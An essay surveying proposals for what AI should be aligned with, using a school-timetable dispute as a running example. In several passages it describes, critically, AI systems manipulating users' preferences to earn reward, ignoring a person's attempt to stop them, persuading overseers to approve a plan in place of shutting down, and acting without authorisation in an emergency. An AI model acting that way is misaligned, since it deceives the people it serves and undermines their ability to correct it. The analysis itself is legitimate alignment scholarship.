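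Her choices alone can't show which *β* is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour can fit both a person who pursues what she wants and one who acts against what she wants. Developers therefore have to assume how error-prone people are, and that assumption can determine whether they treat a refusal as evidence of what she wants.

*Assistance games*, a design that the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell helped to develop, build in some caution. The person and the machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. A machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to let her stop it, because her doing so is evidence that it has misunderstood the goal. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, and one that assumes a low *β* may already be certain enough to ignore her.

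Preferentism still has a good defence. Comparisons are easy to collect, and developers can test a model of someone's preferences against her next choice. Preferentism counts the preferences of a monk and a currency trader without ranking their ways of life. It also lets the mother say no without justifying herself. Under the alternatives, someone has to judge whether her wish is informed, reasonable or a genuine value, and that person may misunderstand her or have an interest in the answer.

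### Adding up everyone's preferences

For the 1,000 people, a preferentist can appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the system and all the people satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the people have the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, and that the system prefers *x* to *y* whenever everybody does. The system's objective must then be a weighted sum like the planners' *V*, with each person's utility in place of a goal.

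Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider themselves equally likely to be any of them. Anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to say which assumption they reject.

One reason to reject aligning AI with the sum of people's preferences is that the sum gives no weight to fair procedure. Suppose two children want the last place at a school, and it is worth 1 to each. Giving the place to the first child produces a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin, which gives each child an expected 0.5. If sending the first child saves a dollar on buses, the system skips the coin toss, and the second child never has a chance. A preferentist can reply that parents dislike unfair procedures and that this dislike belongs in the total. But a large enough saving can still outweigh that dislike, and the system would then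 skip the coin toss again.

The theorem also doesn't determine which preferences to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between preferences about one's own welfare, all-things-considered preferences, and whatever preferences a training method happens to collect. As with Hausman's account of preference, the choice among them determines whether the mother in household A counts as for or against the new timetable.

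Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but their answers wouldn't show that developers should build it. One remedy is to give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most of the people who label training data don't recognise an insult to a minority, a chatbot trained on the majority view will learn to treat the insult as harmless. Developers could instead ask the people most likely to be hurt by the insult.

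The district's preferentist system might still respond sensibly to the 200 refusals. If they lead it to estimate that a lost minute matters even 1.1 times as much as a gained one, the milder timetable from the last section has the higher total. However, the refusals count only by changing this estimate. If the new timetable still has the higher total after the revision, the system adopts it, and the 200 who refused have no further claim.

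### Standards that suit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the final target because people construct them from values and reasons. Preferences are also often incomplete. The mother may have no settled view of how much free time would make up for a quarrel with her neighbours, but a utility function has to specify an amount.

Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on both its current instructions and how well it carries them out. If the assistant maximises its total reward over months, it gains by steering the user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy. For example, an assistant that scores a point whenever the mother approves its draft could score more by talking her out of her principles.

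One possible fix is to design the system to have no preference about which instructions it is given. It would still do its best under whichever instructions it had, but it would have no reason to influence them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

They accept training on preferences for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. For anything broader, they propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A good assistant acknowledges its uncertainty about what someone wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and leaves the choice to them. It puts their values ahead of a passing request, lets those values develop without manipulation, and respects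 other people.

Under this standard, the mother's assistant could check that she knows about the extra hour and would then vote no. If she told it to forge her neighbours' votes, it should refuse.

The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think this training already aligns chatbots with the standards of a role, although its developers describe it as aligning them with preferences.

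Role standards are less useful for the 200, because people disagree about what a good planner does. The analyst in Pidd's parody would say that a good planner sells the correct timetable to people who don't understand it. A good benefits officer might apply the one-year rule to every newcomer. Unless the people affected help write the standard, a system that performs its role perfectly will reproduce whatever is wrong with the institution.

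### Recording the reason along with the choice

A list of preferences shows that the mother ranks the current timetable first, but it would look the same if a neighbour had bullied her into that ranking. To distinguish the two cases, Edelman and colleagues want *thick models of value*, which record why someone values something, what it means in their community, and how it relates to their other values. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say.

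They suggest several kinds of structure. Developers can admit only values that are part of living well and exclude those that are only a means to something else, as the moral graph's value cards did. They can require that a norm be one that a community practises and accepts. They can also look at how values arise. Honesty, for example, may have become a value because it is useful to many people in many situations. They can also require that a new value improve on an old one, for example by taking account of something the old one overlooked.

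If the assistant records that the mother refuses to benefit if it makes her neighbours worse off, it can predict how she would respond to a new bus route that saves her time but lengthens household C's journey. It can also look for a timetable she would support, perhaps one in which the families who gain pay for C's childcare. It could do neither if it knew only how she ranked two timetables.

There is little evidence for thick models. Edelman and colleagues call them "still mostly theoretical" and list few implementations. The main one is the moral graph, which its developers had not yet used to train a chatbot. Thick models are also hard to verify. A prediction that the mother will vote yes can be checked against her vote, but it is less clear what would disprove the claim that she values fairness rather than her neighbours' good opinion. Edelman and colleagues also leave open how to tell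 whether an AI is helping someone think about values or subtly manipulating them.

Requiring that a community accept a norm may also entrench prejudice, as Beetham's test of shared beliefs could, because the one-year rule would pass if residents agreed with it. The requirement that values improve might eventually count against the rule, but if the same residents judge what counts as an improvement, they may see nothing to correct.

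Thick models also give power to whoever does the interpreting. If a mother on fixed shifts says "I'd lose my job", a model that leaves out mere means to an end would drop her objection unless an interviewer coaxed her into restating it as a deeper value, such as security for her children. A parent who talks about unhurried mornings would not have to restate anything. Defenders of thick models can reply that preferentists interpret people too, because someone must choose the options and the value of *β*. They also want people to be able to inspect and contest the values a system attributes to them. That would help, but a mother would still find it easier to recognise her own vote than a model of her values.

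### Constitutions that companies write

Companies that make chatbots have added written principles to training on preferences. Anthropic published a constitution for its models in 2023 and another in 2026, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. The model answers a question, critiques its answer using the constitution, and writes a revised answer, and the developers train it on the revisions. They then use an AI's judgements of further answers to train a reward model. The method still relies on judgements about which answers are better, but an AI makes many of them by applying the written principles.

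According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), the main alignment methods steer chatbots to follow users' instructions, advance developers' interests and avoid various harms. On that description, an assistant should carry out the mother's "no" because she is the user. The 200 people aren't users of the district's system, so their refusal would matter only if the district told the system to consider it, or if the developer's idea of harm included losing an hour a day.

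Gabriel and Geoff Keeling make a related criticism of the common aim that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). The two philosophers argue that this aim gives too little guidance when an AI's actions affect several parties, and that the usual justification for it is of the wrong kind.

Even a clear principle leaves room for interpretation. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot instructed to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such choices are a normal part of applying principles, citing findings that the principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of preference-labelling data. Many of these choices appear only in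 the answers a model gives once in use, so an auditor who tests it on a different set of answers can miss them.

Parents who read a constitution therefore can't be sure how a system would treat their refusal. Kolt and colleagues also criticize companies for often choosing their principles opaquely and with too little public input. Buyers may not check developers' claims about alignment either. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company said its method aligned them with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

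### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at people's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. A system that applied this to the timetable would predict whether the 200 would still refuse after learning everything relevant and reflecting on it for as long as they needed.

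This is attractive because household C's mistake about its own loss shouldn't decide the matter, and a prejudice that a resident would give up after getting to know some newcomers shouldn't determine the newcomers' benefits. But if the system predicts that the 200 would eventually agree, it can overrule them today in the name of their own wishes, and they can't check the prediction.

The AI researcher Abram Demski proposes *legitimate deliberation* as a target instead. He starts from *endorsement*:

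$$P_1\big(x \mid P_2(x) \in [a,b]\big) \in [a,b]$$

Alice endorses Bob's opinion about *x* if learning that his probability for *x* lies between *a* and *b* would bring hers into the same range. Say Alice thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the new timetable will make her daughter late. If learning that Bob, who drives the school bus, puts the chance between 70 and 80 percent would move her estimate to 75, she endorses his opinion. She endorses his decisions if she is willing to copy his best guess about what to do.

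Demski doesn't want an AI to maximise endorsement. Such a system would learn what makes people defer and search for the option most likely to make them do it. That option would probably exploit a flaw in how people decide whom to trust. The AI persuaders' flood of claims may have worked by exploiting such a flaw. Choosing at random among well-endorsed options, instead of always taking the top one, would reduce the danger.

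Demski uses *legitimacy* to mean the standard people are trying to meet when they decide what to endorse. People already recognise some reasoning as illegitimate, which is why a contract someone signs while drunk may not be enforceable.

The distinction matters when a system can predict a refusal. Suppose an AI fully trusts the feedback it will receive and expects people to say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday. It shuts down on Tuesday, as they would want. But the same AI might persuade them by Wednesday to approve of its plan, then treat their approval as proof that the plan was good. Demski therefore wants the AI to trust only feedback from a legitimate process, which excludes feedback obtained through manipulation.

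Coherent extrapolated volition aims at the conclusions people would reach after ideal reflection, while Demski's proposal concerns the reasoning that people and AI systems do along the way. The two may still be close, because any account of extrapolation needs criteria for which changes of mind are legitimate.

An objection to both is that people's ideas of legitimacy may be as underdetermined as their values. One parent may think a timetable needs a majority vote, another that it needs the approval of sleep researchers, and a third that no family should have to move without its consent. Each standard could lead to a different timetable, and under each the other parents' complaints could count as illegitimate. A defender can answer that people have to start with the standards they have and use them, one step at a time, to settle disagreements about the standards. Demski hopes a roughly legitimate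 system would help people correct its errors, but he doesn't guarantee that it would, and he thinks legitimacy may be as complex as human values.

The system also has to judge other people's reasoning. If the 200 have read a leaflet that contains a mistake, the system has to decide how much the mistake discredits their refusal. A system that is overconfident in its own reasoning could find a flaw in almost any refusal.

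### Agreements that people make or would make

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling later argue that AI should be aligned with principles that fair processes produce. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. On this view, the 200 can ask whether the district's system follows a principle that came from a process in which they had a fair say. If it does, the district can sometimes overrule them without claiming to know what they really want.

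People can't convene a fair process for every decision an AI makes. Levine and colleagues therefore propose *resource-rational contractualism*, in which a system approximates the agreement that people would reach, and spends more effort on it when the stakes justify the cost. They take the ideal agreement to be the one that maximises the *Nash product*, which multiplies together how much each person gains compared with having no deal:

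$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

The table applies this to the three households and two invented alternatives, treating a minute as equally valuable to everyone:

| Timetable | Household A | Household B | Household C | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | +60 | −10 | −15 | 35 | No deal |
| Alternative 1 | +30 | +2 | +3 | 35 | 180 |
| Alternative 2 | +20 | +5 | +5 | 30 | 500 |

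The new timetable is ruled out because B and C are better off without a deal. Alternative 2 wins despite its lower total because the product of the gains is small when anyone gains very little.

The result depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose that, under a new state law, each household loses 20 minutes if they can't agree. Compared with that, the timetable first proposed leaves A 80 minutes better off, B 10 and C 5. B and C now have a reason to accept the plan they had refused, although it takes as much time from them as before. San Francisco's families were closer to this position than Boston's. Whoever controls what happens when talks fail can therefore get an agreement without improving the plan.

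Levine and colleagues describe three ways for a system to approximate an agreement, with varying amounts of effort. It can follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation, or bring the real people together. They tested the first two on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the harder half of the cases, following a rule would prevent an outcome that benefits everyone. For example, the agent might need a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it can't reach.

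When told to apply rules, the models did well on the easy cases but much worse on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost always correct but produced the most text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Asking the models to choose a method first gave results between those two.

However, the researchers wrote the cases and set the correct answers according to what the parties would agree to. The scores therefore show that the models can simulate a bargain, not that an absent collaborator would accept it. Once someone has refused, a simulation in which they say yes is poor evidence. By the logic of the proposal, the system should respond to an unexpected refusal by trying a method that uses more resources, because the refusal shows that the simulation missed something.

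Levine and colleagues assume that the parties seek mutual benefit, though they mention Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection as an alternative. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation. This might help people with little bargaining power, since an impartial judge can ask whether it is fair that B and C would lose 20 minutes if the talks fail.

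Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour contractualism. When people can't agree, they suggest that each side can use its own system if it hardly affects anyone else. The mother and her neighbour could then have assistants that give different advice, but they would still need a single timetable for the school bus.

### Living together without agreeing

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at a single ethics. They think alignment researchers can do without it, much as mathematicians can build a consistent geometry without Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

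Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together through conventions and institutions that manage conflict. A person may obey a court ruling she dislikes because she considers the court legitimate, because she fears punishment, because the legal system generally benefits her, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit the norms of the context they operate in, let communities customise them, keep adapting, and answer to many centres of authority instead of one.

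A district that followed this advice would treat the 200 refusals as a conflict to settle, without trying to prove either side wrong. Schools could choose their own hours wherever the bus schedule allowed, and an established procedure would settle the rest. The approach suits chatbots better than timetables, because the same chatbot can follow different norms in different communities.

The difficulty is that people can live together under unjust rules. Leibo and colleagues give federal enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* as one example of stability through coercion. Many white Southerners rejected that decision, and the segregation they defended was a stable local norm. The government was right to override them, but explaining why requires a view about equality as well as a way of managing conflict. Leibo and colleagues do allow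 for widely shared procedural norms and condemnations of extreme acts, which they defend as practical protections for a plural society.

They also propose dropping the usual distinction between fact and opinion, although they concede that better information can resolve some disagreements. Household C's mistaken belief that it would lose an hour is an example. The district could correct this error with a letter instead of treating it as a difference in local norms and negotiating over it.

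### Leaving values to institutions

Much of what these proposals require of AI systems may be the job of institutions. Abiri separates alignment from legitimacy, and someone who accepts that separation could argue that the district's system doesn't need to understand what walking to school means to household B, because the school board should hear from the family, choose the objective and answer to voters. On this view, a system that interprets the family's values and adjusts the timetable to fit them takes over part of the board's job, even if it interprets them well.

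Kolt and colleagues take a similar approach to what AI should be aligned with. They want AI systems to comply with laws made by legitimate institutions, as if the systems were human. For example, an AI that markets a product would have to refrain from fraud, whether or not fraud law formally applies to it. They present this as a minimum that other approaches can build on. But the law has gaps and differs between countries, and the one-year rule that excludes newcomers may be legal.

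The board still needs to know why people object, and it may rely on an AI to summarise thousands of comments. In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which a model learns to sound calm and recommend compromise, and so hides disagreements between incompatible values. A summary saying that residents "broadly support a balanced approach" would conceal that 200 people are about to lose an hour a day. The AI should report their refusal separately, in their own words, and leave the compromise to the board.

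### When waiting for consent is dangerous

Seeking consent takes time, and some harms are too serious to delay preventing them. Levine and colleagues think AI agents should be only "reasonably" steerable, so that users can't direct them to harm others severely or permanently. If a man asks an assistant to help him poison his neighbour's well, it should refuse whether or not he agrees.

Acting against people's wishes requires a stronger justification than declining to help them. Suppose a water company's AI system detects a toxin, and the manager on duty refuses to shut off the supply because 20,000 homes would lose water. Waiting for a public meeting could kill people. But a system that closes the valves whenever its confidence is high enough acts without authorization, and nobody may be able to stop it if the sensor is faulty.

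The company and its regulator can settle much of this before an emergency. They could authorise the system to shut off the supply for up to six hours when readings from two independent sensors exceed a published limit, and give a named engineer the power to reopen it. Residents could then object to the limit or the six hours while there is still time to change the rule.
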